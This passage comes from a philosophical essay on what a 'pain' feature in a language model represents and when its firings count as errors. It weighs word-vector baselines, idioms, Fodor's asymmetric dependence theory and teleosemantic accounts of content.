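| Text on which the feature fires | The list | Pain talk | The English word "pain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My brother is a pain in the neck." | Correct | Correct if the idiom still brings up pain | Correct |
| "My knee has been throbbing since I fell this morning." | Correct | Correct | Error |
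| "Oh, the agony." | Correct | Correct | Error |
| "Patient denies pain." | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "Je voudrais du pain." | Error, unless someone adds bread | Error | Error |

The proposal that the feature represents the word "pain" is the easiest to test. It fits a feature that fires on "pain" and little else, but it poorly explains one that also fires on "throbbing" and "douleur".

### How a worn metaphor becomes a sense

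"A pain in the neck" presumably began as a comparison between dealing with somebody and having a sore neck. A listener who had never heard it would have needed to think of the ache to understand it. Most speakers no longer need to. They have shortened the phrase to "my brother is a pain" and "this form is a pain to fill in", which mention no body part that could ache. The short version has its own grammar, because a person can have a pain in the bodily sense but cannot be one. It also supports different conclusions, since calling someone a pain doesn't suggest that a painkiller would help. "Nuisance" is now one of the meanings of "pain" in English, so "my brother is a pain" is literally true if he is annoying. "That spreadsheet was a migraine in twelve columns" is still a metaphor, which a reader has to work out from what migraines are like.

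Other features respond to established senses of a word without anyone calling it a mistake. Grindrod examined the features of a small one-layer model that were active on "growing" in a sentence from the opening of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator finds himself "growing grim". A feature for the word "grow" reached 45% of its maximum activation. Judging by its automatic label, this feature appears to respond more strongly to literal increases in size or quantity. But "become" is also an established sense of "grow", so it would be odd to say that the feature misrepresents the narrator as getting bigger.

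Grief is harder to classify. Tagliabue and colleagues define pain to include it, and point out that people ordinarily use "pain" for unpleasant emotional experiences as well as physical ones. Perhaps grief is literally painful, because it hurts and the bereaved want the hurting to stop. Or perhaps "pain" first applied to the body, and "a painful loss" is an old metaphor that has become an established sense of the word. Either way, the feature's firing on "the pain of losing her" is correct.

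The two readings of grief differ over sentences that don't contain the word "pain". If grief is a kind of pain, a pain feature should fire on "I still set the table for two". If grief only shares a word with bodily pain, that firing needs another explanation. Tagliabue and colleagues mention a reason to group the two together. In people, brain activity related to pain carries a general signal, roughly "this hurts", along with information about the source. Touching a hot stove and being told off by a teacher can share the general signal while differing in almost everything else. Tagliabue and colleagues speculate that language models may learn a similar division. A sore neck and an irritating brother don't seem to be linked so directly. Grief therefore fits best with bodily pain under one general property, while nuisance looks more like a separate sense of the word. A researcher has to settle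 both cases before counting a feature's errors, because the error rate depends on them.

### What word vectors can do without context

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz tested how much of a pain direction's behaviour could come from vocabulary alone by repeating the analysis of Tagliabue and colleagues without a language model. The study used three published sets of static word vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, which summarise which words tend to appear near each word in a large body of text. A word's vector is the same in every context, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". Barenholtz represented each sentence by the average of its words' vectors, which discards word order, and then built a pain direction using the same sentences and method as the original analysis.

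The directions separated pain sentences from controls with scores of 0.85 to 0.88 on sentences not used to build them. An independent review had earlier scored at most 0.73 using surface features such as keywords, and concluded that vocabulary did not explain the separation. Barenholtz's result weakens that conclusion, because word vectors contain much more information about vocabulary than a list of keywords does. A sentence with no pain words can still contain many words that usually appear near them.

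Painless injuries also scored below pain. Pain sentences averaged about +0.7 and the main controls about −0.7, while injuries described as painless averaged −0.07 with GloVe, −0.38 with Word2Vec and −0.67 with fastText. The sentences about painless injuries must score lower because they contain words that appear in different contexts from those in the pain sentences. The low scores are not evidence that a system has understood the denial of pain, since an average of word vectors is exactly the same for "I feel numbness, not pain" and "I feel pain, not numbness".

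The first four rows of the table give Barenholtz's comparisons, and the last two give results from a reply by Tagliabue and colleagues, who used four sets of word vectors.

| Test | Static word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Separating pain from controls, natural sentences | 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Separating pain from controls, template sentences | 0.77 to 0.80 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
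| Average position of painless injuries | −0.67 to −0.07 | −0.4 to +0.3 |
| Similarity to fear, both built against neutral sentences | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of the template and natural pain directions | 0.14 to 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Harm to the model minus the user's suffering | −0.44 to +0.30 | +1.03 |

These results give the broad view limited support. A feature that tracked only the vocabulary of pain would pass several of the tests that seemed to show a representation of pain, so passing them gives no reason to prefer *pain* to *pain talk* as the feature's content. Barenholtz found something similar for emotions. Word vectors picked the right one of twelve emotions 41 to 51% of the time from stories whose writer had been forbidden to name the emotion, against about 8% for a random guess. On a set of Reddit comments, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym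 lowered the average score by only about 0.01. Most of the signal came from words associated with the emotions, which is a further reason to think the single word "pain" is too narrow a content.

The language models did better than the word vectors in several respects. They separated the sentences more cleanly, although their scores come from the best of many layers. Directions built from templates still separated pain from intense pleasant experiences in the models, but not in the word vectors. The models' pain direction also overlapped more with sadness (0.38, against 0.10 to 0.19 for the word vectors) and promoted fitting words such as "hurt", "shame" and "worthless". Barenholtz treats the word vectors as a baseline, since nothing they achieve requires processing the sentence in context. The comparison doesn't show whether the models' advantage comes from richer associations between words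 or from something of a different kind.

In the October 2026 version of their study, Tagliabue and colleagues reply that separating two sets of sentences is easy. Word vectors reproduced the separation but not the direction's other properties. The directions built from templates and from natural sentences largely agree in the language models, but mostly don't in the word vectors. The language models also score conversations in which the user mistreats the model well above conversations in which the user is suffering. With word vectors, this gap is small or reversed, because both kinds of conversation contain words such as "abuse" and "shock". Two of the four sets of word vectors also rank philosophical musing highest, whereas the language models rank gaslighting highest.

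Changing the pain sentences from the first person to the third lowered their average to about zero in the language models, but in the word vectors it raised the average in two sets, barely affected it in one, and lowered it from +0.68 to +0.29 in fastText.

The reply is convincing against one version of the broad view, on which the direction responds to a bag of words regardless of who is speaking. It does not rule out the more general proposal that the direction represents some property of text. "Talk in which the next speaker is being hurt" is such a property, and it would fit the gap between mistreatment and the user's suffering quite well. Neither side tested idioms. To separate pain from its vocabulary, researchers would need sentences that contain one without the other, as Barenholtz recommends for other properties. For example, "The dentist promised the needle wouldn't hurt, and it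 didn't" uses pain vocabulary but describes no pain, while the sentence about the bathroom floor describes pain without using that vocabulary.

### When every case fits

Defining the feature's content as a bare list of whatever it fires on leaves the disjunction problem unsolved. If the feature next fires on "painstaking", a researcher can add "or painstaking work" to the list and count that firing as correct, so no firing can ever be an error.

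Failures to fire can also be explained away by changing the content assigned to a feature. If a pain feature does not fire for migraines, one could say that its content is *pain other than migraine*. *Covariance II* makes this point about cats. Many cats never cause anyone to think of a cat, and if a person's cat-symbol applied only to the cats that do cause it, it might mean *black-and-white cat*. To prevent this, causal theories have to require that any cat would cause the symbol if it had a fair chance, and explain what a fair chance is.

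A content can be made to fit any pattern of activity perfectly by adding cases for the extra firings and exceptions for the missing ones. But such a content only records when the feature has fired so far. It gives no reason to expect the feature to fire on one new passage and not on another, and it cannot explain a bad prediction as the result of a mistake.

A general property works better as a feature's content. If the content is *pain talk*, the feature misrepresents when it activates on "Je voudrais du pain", because a request for bread does not bring up pain in any sense. The two words are unrelated, since the English "pain" comes from the Latin for a penalty and the French "pain" from the Latin for bread. Activating on the first four letters of "paint" is also an error. On the broad view, the knight, the brother and the chart can count as correct cases while these two still count as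 errors.

Language models do confuse words like these, at least when the words appear outside a sentence. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty, 2025) tested five older models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on whether pairs of English and French words meant the same. When the spelling was identical but the meanings differed, four of the models were right only 0 to 9% of the time. These four scored 100% on words that share both spelling and meaning, so they were answering "same" almost whenever the spelling matched. The fifth model, BLOOMZ, scored 100% on the identically spelled pairs with different meanings, but only because it answered "different" to nearly everything.

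Spelling is often a reasonable guide to meaning. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) compiled lists of words that Dutch and English share, and found 2,806 that match in form and meaning and 511 that match in form alone. Going by spelling would therefore give the right meaning for about 85% of the listed words, though the proportion for French may differ. This makes the feature's firing on the French word *pain* ("bread") easy to understand as an error that comes from relying on spelling in a case where the meanings differ.

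The evidence is indirect, however, because Tanwar and colleagues recorded the models' answers rather than their features, and presented the words in isolation. When they named a language and offered two definitions of a word, the models did about as well on the misleading words as on others. In "Je voudrais du pain", the three words before "pain" also clearly identify the language as French. Nobody appears to have measured whether a pain feature fires there in a current model.

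### What could limit the list

Someone who wants to avoid attributing any error to the feature can still propose that it represents *pain talk or bread*, or look for a more general property that covers both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the second option for a person who confuses foxes with dogs even in good conditions, and who may have only a representation of the dog family. The broad view therefore needs a principle that includes idioms but excludes bread. Without one, it has no more reason to count the brother as a correct case than to count bread as one.

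Fodor's ban on open-ended disjunctions excludes "literal pain, or fictional pain, or whatever else makes the feature fire", but it doesn't exclude finite disjunctions such as *pain talk or bread*.

Naturalness is a stronger requirement, associated mainly with David Lewis. The proposal is to prefer contents that pick out real similarities over those that pick out arbitrary collections. Pain, for example, is a more natural property than *pain or bread*. It is hard to say, though, what counts as natural for a system that deals only in text. Bodily pain is a useful category for a doctor, but a text predictor may have more use for categories such as medical notes or complaints.

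Autoencoders do not reliably find natural categories either. In Grindrod's example, feature absorption can produce a feature for women's names except "Lily". He compares the pieces that an autoencoder finds to strips of paper. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet and cut each sheet into ten columns, the same strips would help to rebuild many different words but would have nothing to do with what the words mean. A pain feature could likewise be useful for rebuilding activations without having any natural content.

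One could instead favor simplicity and penalize a content for both its length and the firings it fails to cover. In the invented sample of 1,000 firings, suppose each item in a content adds 50 points to its penalty and each uncovered firing adds 1. *Literal pain* has one item and misses 600 firings, so its penalty is 650. The list of five gets 250 + 20 = 270. *Pain talk* gets only 50 + 20 = 70, and adding French bread and pieces of "paint" to it would raise the total to 150. So the best content is pain talk, and the 20 stray firings are errors.

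If the researcher collects 10,000 firings in the same proportions, *pain talk* gets a penalty of 50 + 200 = 250, while *pain talk, or French bread, or a piece of "paint"* still gets 150. Bread has become part of the content, although the feature hasn't changed. Penalizing the percentage of uncovered firings would remove the effect of sample size, but a mistake that was common enough would still count as correct. That seems wrong. *Covariance II* points out that someone can systematically take shrews for mice, and a regular mistake is still a mistake. Simplicity also depends on the language of description. *Pain talk* is one item only because English has a short phrase for it, and anybody could coin a short word for *pain talk or bread*.

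The remaining candidate is explanatory use, on which a feature should have the content that best explains what the model gets right and wrong because of it. *Pain talk* could explain why "wince" becomes more likely in a thriller and "tenderness" in a hospital note. It could also explain an error, if the feature fired on the French word "pain" (bread) and made "painkillers" a more likely continuation than "butter". Adding bread to the content would lose that explanation without supplying another, because no single change to the next-word probabilities suits both text about bread and text about pain. Unlike naturalness and simplicity, this test excludes bread no matter how often the feature fires on it.

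But the broad view may not work for the idioms. It began from the claim that much the same words follow in all these cases, and that claim is least secure for the idiom about the brother. "Neck" is a good guess after "He is a pain in the". Once the sentence is over, though, the model should predict words about borrowed money or loud music, and a feature that kept favouring "ibuprofen" and "doctor" would make its predictions worse. In that case the best explanation would be that the feature had misrepresented both the brother and the loaf as pain.

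## Fodor's answer: errors depend on correct cases

If the feature misrepresents the brother as pain, something has to make pain its content even though annoying brothers also set it off. Fodor argued in *Psychosemantics* (1987), and in revised form in *A Theory of Content* (1990), that errors depend on correct cases and not the other way round. A cow on a dark night produces the horse state H only because it looks like a horse and horses produce H. Horses would still produce H even if nobody ever mistook a cow for one. Lancaster University's course notes, *Fodor*, illustrate this with naming and paging. You can name a person without ever paging them, but you can't page them until they have a name.

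### The four conditions

Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, lists the conditions in the 1990 version. Applied to the horse example, H means *horse* if all of these hold:

1. It is a law that horses cause H.
2. Horses have actually caused H on some occasions.
3. Whatever else actually causes H does so only because horses do, and horses would still cause H if it did not.
4. Things other than horses have actually caused H on some occasions.

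Fodor offers these as sufficient for content, so a state that fails one of them may still have content for some other reason.

The law can have exceptions. Hilary Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, compares Fodor's laws to a geologist's rule that one layer of rock lies below another, other things being equal. Putnam thinks even this kind of law is too strict a requirement here, and that horses only have to produce H frequently.

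To rule out lookalikes, Fodor added the requirement that actual horses have caused thoughts of horses. In Boghossian's example, Pluto has a liquid, ABC, that no human could tell apart from water. If we met it, it would make us think of water, so a theory based only on what would cause the thought would imply that the thought is about *water or ABC*. ABC has never caused anyone's thoughts, so the requirement excludes it. Boghossian objects that no unicorn has ever caused a thought either, so the concept of a unicorn could not be basic and would have to be built out of others, such as *horse* and *horn*.

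The requirement that other things also cause H is the robustness condition. A saddle or the sound of hooves can make someone think of a horse, and the thought is still about horses. Such thoughts needn't be mistakes. In another of Boghossian's examples, thinking about platypuses leads someone to think that cows are mammals, which is true. Robustness separates this kind of meaning from the way smoke means fire. Without it, Fodor feared, nearly everything with a regular cause would mean something. (A feature that fires on "Patient denies pain" may also be about pain without being in error, which is a proposal of its own.)

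The condition that does most of the work is the third, asymmetric dependence. To "break" the law that horses cause H is to consider a situation in which they don't. Philosophers call such a situation a possible world, meaning a complete way things might have been, and they call it near if it differs little from the actual one. Fodor distrusted definitions in these terms but used them for want of anything better. Let d₁ be the distance to the nearest world in which horses cause H and nothing else does. Let d₂ be the distance to the nearest world in which something else causes H and horses do not. Asymmetric dependence holds when

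d₁ < d₂

With better lighting, cows would stop causing H but horses would still cause it, so d₁ is fairly small. For d₂, horses would have to stop causing H while cows that look like horses still caused it, which is a much stranger change.

Fodor also rules out *horse or cow* as the meaning of H this way. If horses stopped causing H, cows would stop too, so the law that horses or cows cause H would fail. But if someone learned to recognise cows in the dark, cows would no longer cause H, and that law would fail even though horses still caused H.

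### Why the dependence has to be present

In Fodor's account, "only because horses do" describes a dependence that holds at a single time, not the history of how H came about. If the basic link broke now, the others would have to break now as well. Fodor rejects the historical reading because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. Food makes a dog salivate, and after training, a bell does too. The bell works only because the food worked first, yet salivation is not a thought about food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, by Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, adds the case of someone who acquires a dog-representation entirely by looking at foxes. The foxes came first, but we don't want the representation to mean *fox*.

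Cummins uses a similar case against Fodor in *Covariance II*. A tribe needs mice for a potion, but mice have become so rare that the children practise on shrews. One girl, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse. Her internal state exists because the tribe wants mice, and it responds to mice only because she trained on shrews. Cummins argues that neither the link to mice nor the link to shrews is more basic, so Fodor's theory gives the content *shrew or mouse*, though she is plainly thinking of a mouse. Fodor again replies that only her current dispositions count, which Cummins finds ad hoc.

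"Now" is easy to specify, at least for a language model, because once training is finished, the model's weights determine any dependence between its responses.

### Pain and nuisance

The idiom "pain in the neck" seems to support Fodor's answer. It borrows a word for bodily pain, so nuisances seem to make the feature fire only because pains do. But if nobody called people a pain, sore knees would still hurt and people would still say so.

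But the borrowing happened long ago, and a worn idiom may no longer depend on the literal meaning, even among speakers. People still "dial" numbers on telephones that have no dial, and if English speakers switched tomorrow to "ache" for every bodily pain, they could go on calling their brothers a pain. A fresh metaphor still depends on the literal meaning. If "migraine" stopped standing for a kind of headache, readers could not work out what was wrong with a spreadsheet that "was a migraine in twelve columns".

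These are facts about English and its speakers, and they need not hold for the feature. A child usually feels pain before learning idioms about it, while a model encounters literal and idiomatic uses of "pain" in the same training text. The model might process "a pain in the neck" with the same machinery it uses for "a pain in my knee", in which case the feature's response to the idiom could depend on its response to literal pain. Or it might have learned the idiom as a unit with its own connections, in which case there would be no such dependence. Either could be true whether or not English speakers still connect the idiom with literal pain.

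*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) considers a related proposal, that the words a model produces mean whatever was the dominant cause of the same expressions in the training data. One objection is that a name with many bearers may have no dominant cause. If it does have one, the results can be absurd. For example, a model telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be referring to a famous boxer. Dominance also differs from dependence. Adding a million complaints about brothers to the training text might make nuisance the dominant cause of "pain", but it wouldn't by itself show which of the model's responses depended on which others.

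If the feature's links to pain and to nuisance turned out to be independent, neither pain nor nuisance would meet Fodor's conditions, since each would have a competing cause whose link to the feature didn't depend on it. Cummins expects this pattern in a genuinely disjunctive concept. Fodor's theory would then support the broad content *pain or nuisance* for the worn idiom, but could still treat the feature's response to a fresh metaphor as dependent on pain.

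### Where to break the link

There is more than one way to stop pain from making the feature fire. Pain causes people to write certain words, and the words cause the firing, so one could interfere at either stage. Suppose the feature responds mainly to the word "pain" but also to a few others:

| Change | Does bodily pain still make the feature fire? | Do nuisances? |
|---|---|---|
| Writers drop the idiom | Yes | No |
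| The model learns to recognise the idiom | Yes | No |
| The model stops responding to the word "pain" | Only through other words, such as "throbbing" | No |
| Writers use another word for bodily pain but keep the idiom | Only through other words | Yes |

If writers dropped the idiom, or the model learned to recognise it, nuisances would stop activating the feature and pain would still activate it, as Fodor requires. He also requires that if pain stopped activating the feature, nuisances would stop too. This holds if the model stops responding to the word "pain", but not if writers start using a different word for pain.

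Cummins found the same difficulty with mice and shrews. Shrews trigger the mouse-state because they look like mice. To get Fodor's result, we have to imagine breaking the mouse link between the mousey look and the state, but the shrew link between the shrew and the look. No single rule for where to break the links works for both. Cummins admits that this objection isn't decisive, because Fodor could specify a different place for each link. But Cummins thinks a definition that needs such careful adjustment no longer explains why the state means *mouse*.

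### The text between the pain and the feature

Breaking the link between the word and the feature gives Fodor's account the right answer about nuisances. This suggests a less welcome possibility, that the feature's content is the word itself.

Adams and Aizawa's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general problem, which Fodor also discussed. Suppose, unrealistically, that dogs produce someone's dog-state through one visual appearance only. If that appearance stopped producing the state, dogs would no longer produce it either. But if dogs came to look different, the old appearance would still produce the state. The link from dogs to the state therefore depends on the link from the appearance to the state, and not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions the state means the appearance. A feature that fires only on the word "pain" is in the same position. If it stopped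 responding to the word, no one's pain could activate it, but if people stopped writing about their pains, the word would still activate it when it appeared in a dictionary.

Fodor has two replies to this. First, he bans open-ended lists, which excludes the endless variety of glimpses and smells that can make someone think of a cow. Second, he thinks it matters that a concept responds to dogs, but not how it does so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* explains that he regards whatever connects the concept to dogs, such as knowing that they bark, as a mere "engineering" fact. Text could count as engineering in the same way. Boghossian doubts the ban on lists but accepts it for the sake of argument, and reads the theory as comparing only distant causes with one another. On that reading, the theory compares pains with nuisances, not with words. Adams and Aizawa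 (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, challenge both of Fodor's reasons for excluding nearby causes.

The ban on open-ended lists is harder to defend for a language model than for a person. A person can always acquire a new belief that makes some new glimpse count as a sign of a cow, but a finished model's weights and vocabulary are fixed. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁶⁴⁰ passages of 128 tokens, and the weights already determine whether the feature fires on each one. So the list of passages that set it off is closed, though too long for anyone to write down.

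Fodor could still reasonably object that the passages on the list have no wording in common. Suppose a diary begins by explaining that "the forecast" is the writer's code for the state of her back. "The forecast is bad again" then reports pain, though in almost any other document it would be about the weather. If a feature fired on that sentence in the diary, we could describe the list briefly in terms of pain but could not practically describe it in terms of words.

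Varied descriptions rule out the word "pain" as what the feature represents. If a feature also fires on "throbbing", on "douleur" and on the sentence about the bathroom floor, then pains can still activate it after it is disconnected from the word "pain". But according to the same encyclopedia entry, this doesn't automatically mean that the feature represents the distant cause, pain itself. With many routes, neither the link from pains nor the link from any one wording is basic, because neither depends on the other. Each wording would still fire the feature even if pains no longer led anyone to write it, and pains would still fire the feature if any one wording stopped working.

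The remaining candidate is *pain talk*, the general property that all these passages share. It fits Fodor's conditions well, because pains activate the feature only through talk about them, and talk about invented pains would activate it without any real ones. Fodor wanted conditions that don't mention meaning, and "talk about pain" does mention it, but this isn't circular if we can first explain separately what the writers meant. To prefer *pain* to *pain talk*, one has to accept that text is only a route from pains to the feature. That is plausible for someone reading a letter from a friend with a bad back, who also knows about the friend and about backs from other experience, but it is harder to defend for a model that has only ever received text.

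### Causes that don't need pain at all

Asymmetric dependence has to hold for everything else that actually causes the state, so a single independent cause defeats it. Mariano finds such causes in spelling. The letters c-o-w occur in "cowage", the name of a plant, and cowage would lead people to write those letters even if cows didn't. The same problem arises for "pain", whose letters occur in "paint" and "painstaking".

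Whether this matters for a feature depends on why the feature fires. If the model splits "paint" into "pain" and "t", the feature may fire on the first piece because it fires on the word "pain". Removing the response to the word would then also remove the response to "paint", while a model that took better account of the "t" would lose only the response to "paint". Fodor's theory therefore correctly classifies "paint" as a mistake. But if the autoencoder has merged two separate directions into one feature, the response to "paint" would remain even if the response to pain were lost. The feature would then fail Fodor's condition because of a flaw in the dictionary.

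The philosopher Ned Block raised a broader objection about spelling, which Mariano quotes from Fodor's book. The letters c-o-w could have meant *tree*. In a world where they did, trees would cause people to write them and cows would not, so the letters can't depend on cows. Fodor replied that Block had made two changes, removing the link with cows and adding one with trees, and that with all else equal we should make only the first. Adams and Aizawa, in *Fodorian semantics, pathologies, and "Block's problem"* (1993), agree that the objection doesn't threaten the theory. Mariano disagrees, because independent causes of the same letters already exist in the actual world. French bakers, for example, write p-a-i-n on signs to mean bread. A feature is more likely than a string of letters to avoid this problem, because it can stay inactive on the French word if the model has recognised the text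 as French.

Adams and Aizawa think a different problem, which they call the Pathologies Problem, does threaten Fodor. A drug or a well-placed electrode could presumably produce almost any brain state, whether or not dogs could produce it. If so, hardly any state depends on its proper cause in the way Fodor requires.

Steering is the equivalent of the electrode for language models, and it is routine. Researchers can steer a model with a pain direction even if the text contains nothing about pain. Fodor's condition could be limited to what *actually* causes the state, which would rule out an electrode that nobody inserts, but a feature would then stop meeting the condition as soon as somebody steered with it, even though its responses to text hadn't changed. A better repair would count only causes that arrive through the model's input. This seems reasonable, but Fodor would need to justify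 it without simply saying that steering is not the sort of thing a feature is about.

### Causes that the model can't tell apart

"Pain tore through my arm" could describe real pain in a soldier's memoir or invented pain in a novel. If the surrounding text is also the same, the model has to respond the same way to both, so anything that stopped the feature from firing on the novel's sentence would also stop it from firing on the memoir's.

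Adams and Aizawa's encyclopedia entry describes the equivalent case for minerals. Jadeite and nephrite are different substances, but people once couldn't tell them apart and called both "jade". Breaking the link from jadeite to the thought of jade would have broken the link from nephrite, and vice versa. The dependence is symmetric, so neither mineral is the content. They argue that *jade* isn't the content either, because its link to the thought would break along with either of the others. Fodor's theory therefore can't classify the firing on such a novel as an error, and it doesn't clearly assign any content. Where details such as knights and dragons mark a passage as fiction, one link can break without the other, so the dependence can be asymmetric, as the theory requires for an error. Idiom and fiction may therefore need different treatment even when the same feature fires on both.

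Putnam makes a similar argument about people who pretend to be soldiers. If pretenders didn't cause anyone to say "soldier", he suggests, the most likely reason would be that the word had changed its meaning, and then real soldiers wouldn't cause anyone to say it either. Fodor could point to a world in which people always recognise pretenders, but Putnam thinks that world is very far from ours. Someone who invents a bad back to get off work is even harder for a text model to detect, since their email may contain no clue.

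Boghossian considers this a fault in the theory. Two substances can differ even if we can't detect the difference, and he sees no reason why we shouldn't be able to think about one and not the other. Requiring actual causes doesn't solve the problem. If our lakes had contained traces of ABC, ABC would sometimes have caused thoughts of water, and it still wouldn't be water. Fodor accepted that his view requires us to be able to distinguish a thing from whatever else has actually caused the thought, and he regarded this as a mild commitment.

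Boghossian's intuition is strong for water because people intend the word to refer to the same kind of stuff as the samples around them. It isn't obvious that anything comparable ties a feature to real pain. Fiction also makes up much more than a trace of a model's training text.

Frances Egan raises an even finer version of the problem in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*. She points out that any natural relation a mental state has to cows, it also has to undetached parts of cows and to brief stages in a cow's life. She suspects that no minor adjustment will make theories based on such relations precise enough to choose between these contents.

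### What makes the dependence hold

Fodor's comparison of distances also needs a measure of distance. Boghossian tests the comparison on water and XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks like water but has a different chemistry. Fodor argued that a world where our "water" thoughts respond only to XYZ is more distant than one where they respond only to water. Both worlds require us to be able to tell the liquids apart, but the XYZ world also requires a change in our disposition to apply "water" to the local kind. Boghossian replies that one liquid may be much easier to make detectable than the other. Perhaps a slight alteration of the nose would make XYZ smell foul but leave the smell of water unchanged. The XYZ world could then be nearer by a physical measure. Fodor could avoid this result by giving extra weight to the change in what we intend by "water", but he would then be assuming facts about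 meaning in a theory that is supposed to explain them.

For a network, some measures can be defined without reference to meaning, such as the size of the smallest weight change that would remove one response and keep another. These measures could give conflicting results, since a change that is small in total might affect thousands of connections. Putnam objected that nobody knows how to interpret "if cats didn't cause 'cat'" until somebody describes the situation. For a network, researchers can describe the situation and even produce it, so they can test whether idiomatic firings depend on literal ones.

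Fodor's account must also specify which states the dependence holds between. Horses cause many states besides H, just as sentences about pain activate features for injury and general negativity. Lynne Rudder Baker asked what makes a state caused by a cow a *horse*-state, and returned to the question in the collection on Fodor that Barry Loewer and Georges Rey edited in 1991. Mariano argues that Fodor needs an answer before his conditions can apply. In a language model, a direction and a threshold identify a state numerically, independent of any label, though a researcher may have chosen them because of one.

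The most persistent complaint, made by William Seager, Adams and Aizawa, and several others, is that Fodor leaves the dependence itself unexplained. Adams and Aizawa ask why foxes should be able to produce a pattern of brain chemistry only because dogs can. Fodor can't answer that the pattern means *dog* and we mistake foxes for dogs, because the dependence is supposed to explain the meaning. He holds that a reliable link is enough, however it works. Cummins compares this to defining caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove, which picks something out without explaining it.

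In a network, the connections might explain why errors depend on correct cases. Suppose the word "pain" adds 3 to a feature's strength, the surrounding words of the idiom subtract 1, and the feature fires above 1. It reaches 3 on "a pain in my knee" and 2 on "my brother is a pain", so it fires on both. If the subtraction grows from 1 to 2.5, the strength on the brother sentence drops to 0.5 and the feature fires only on the knee sentence. If the word's contribution falls from 3 to 0, the feature fires on neither. Making it fire only on the brother sentence would take two changes, removing the connection from the word and building a new one from the idiom. The dependence is therefore asymmetric, and the connections fully explain it.

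But the feature's firings on literal and idiomatic uses both rely on the same connection, which starts at the word "pain". This connection explains why the idiomatic use depends on the literal one. It doesn't settle whether the literal use makes the feature about sore knees or only about sentences that describe them.

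## The teleosemantic answer: what training selected the feature to do

The connections between a word and a feature explain how the feature comes to fire, but not why training made and kept those connections. Teleosemantic theories base the feature's content on that history. On these theories, a state is about pain if it has the job of responding to pain, or of helping another part of the system deal with pain. It has that job because of what states like it did in the past.

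### How a function allows for failure

We say that a stopped heart has failed because it still has the function of pumping blood. A stone doesn't pump blood either, but it isn't failing at anything, because it has no such function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a similar example of a malfunctioning pineal gland that has the function of secreting melatonin but can't do so.

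On the usual account, an item's function is whatever effect led selection to favour items of that type. The heart's function is to pump blood, because people have hearts as a result of their ancestors' hearts doing so. Thumping is a side effect, even though it is useful to doctors, because hearts weren't selected for it. This history is the same whether or not a particular heart works, so a heart that can't pump blood still has that function and is failing to perform it.

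Appealing to function repairs a weakness in Dretske's account of information. A signal can't carry the information that a tank has fuel when the tank is empty, but it can have the *function* of carrying that information and fail to perform it. Likewise, a feature with the function of carrying information about pain misrepresents if it fires when there is no pain.

An item can also have a function that it seldom performs. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) gives the example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs, although nearly all of them die without doing so. So even if only 400 of a feature's 1,000 firings are on literal pain, as in the invented sample, its content could still be *literal pain*. That isn't possible on theories that determine content by the best fit to the firings.

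Most of the sentences a model reads are new to it. Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, argues that something quite new can still have a function defined by evolutionary history, because the mechanism that makes it has that history. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* adds that a mechanism working in abnormal conditions can make products that are unable to do their own jobs. A feature's firing on a sentence that nobody has written before can therefore still be a mistake.

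### Producers and consumers

Teleosemantic theories differ on which part of a system determines a state's content. Producer theories appeal to the mechanism that generates the state, and consumer theories appeal to the mechanism that uses it. In a language model, the layers before a feature produce it and the layers after it use it.

Dretske adopted a producer theory in 1986, after his account of the learning period had run into trouble. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever when a tone sounds. Some state in the rat's brain already occurs with the tone, and conditioning connects that state to pressing because of this correlation. The state now has the function of indicating the tone, so if a squeaky hinge sets it off, it misrepresents the hinge. A hinge might also have set it off during training, but on this theory that doesn't matter, because hinges had no part in why the connection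 formed. Karen Neander developed a related theory, on which a state represents whatever it has the function of being caused by.

Millikan and Papineau start from the consumer. In Papineau's version, a consumer whose purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a state R with behaviour B. R then represents the condition under which B will bring about E. His example is the vervet monkey, which has separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the eagle call look up, which is the right response if there is an eagle, so the call means *eagle*.

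The monkeys' eagle call keeps its meaning even if callers often mistake clouds and aeroplanes for eagles. Papineau imagines monkeys so cautious that most of their eagle calls are false alarms. The call has still benefited monkeys only when there really was an eagle, since looking up at a cloud is wasted effort. This answers the disjunction problem directly, because it makes the call's content *eagle* rather than *eagle or cloud*, however many clouds set it off.

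The consumer's purpose can be narrower than survival. Papineau follows Neander in giving each component a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. The heart's function is to pump blood, and it still performs that function when the lungs fail and no oxygen circulates. An edge detector in the visual system represents edges because the mechanism that uses its output to build whole objects treats that output as a sign of edges. The content of a pain feature could therefore depend on the function of the component that uses it, and not on how well the model predicts text overall.

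### The frog and the fly

Frogs snap at small dark things that move past them. In a pond these are mostly flies, but a frog will also snap at a pellet from an air gun. Suppose a state R in the frog's visual system triggers the snap. Frogs have R because it helped their ancestors catch food.

Teleosemantics excludes *fly or pellet* as the content of R. Pellets may trigger R as reliably as flies do, but no frog ever benefited from swallowing one, so pellets don't help explain why frogs have R.

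R could still mean *small, dark, moving thing*, *fly*, or *frog food*. Where frogs evolved, an object that fit one of these descriptions usually fit all three, and the same frogs survived whichever description we choose. Neander prefers *small, dark, moving thing*, because responding to such things is the visual system's own contribution. Millikan prefers *frog food*, because a snap helps the frog only if it catches something nourishing.

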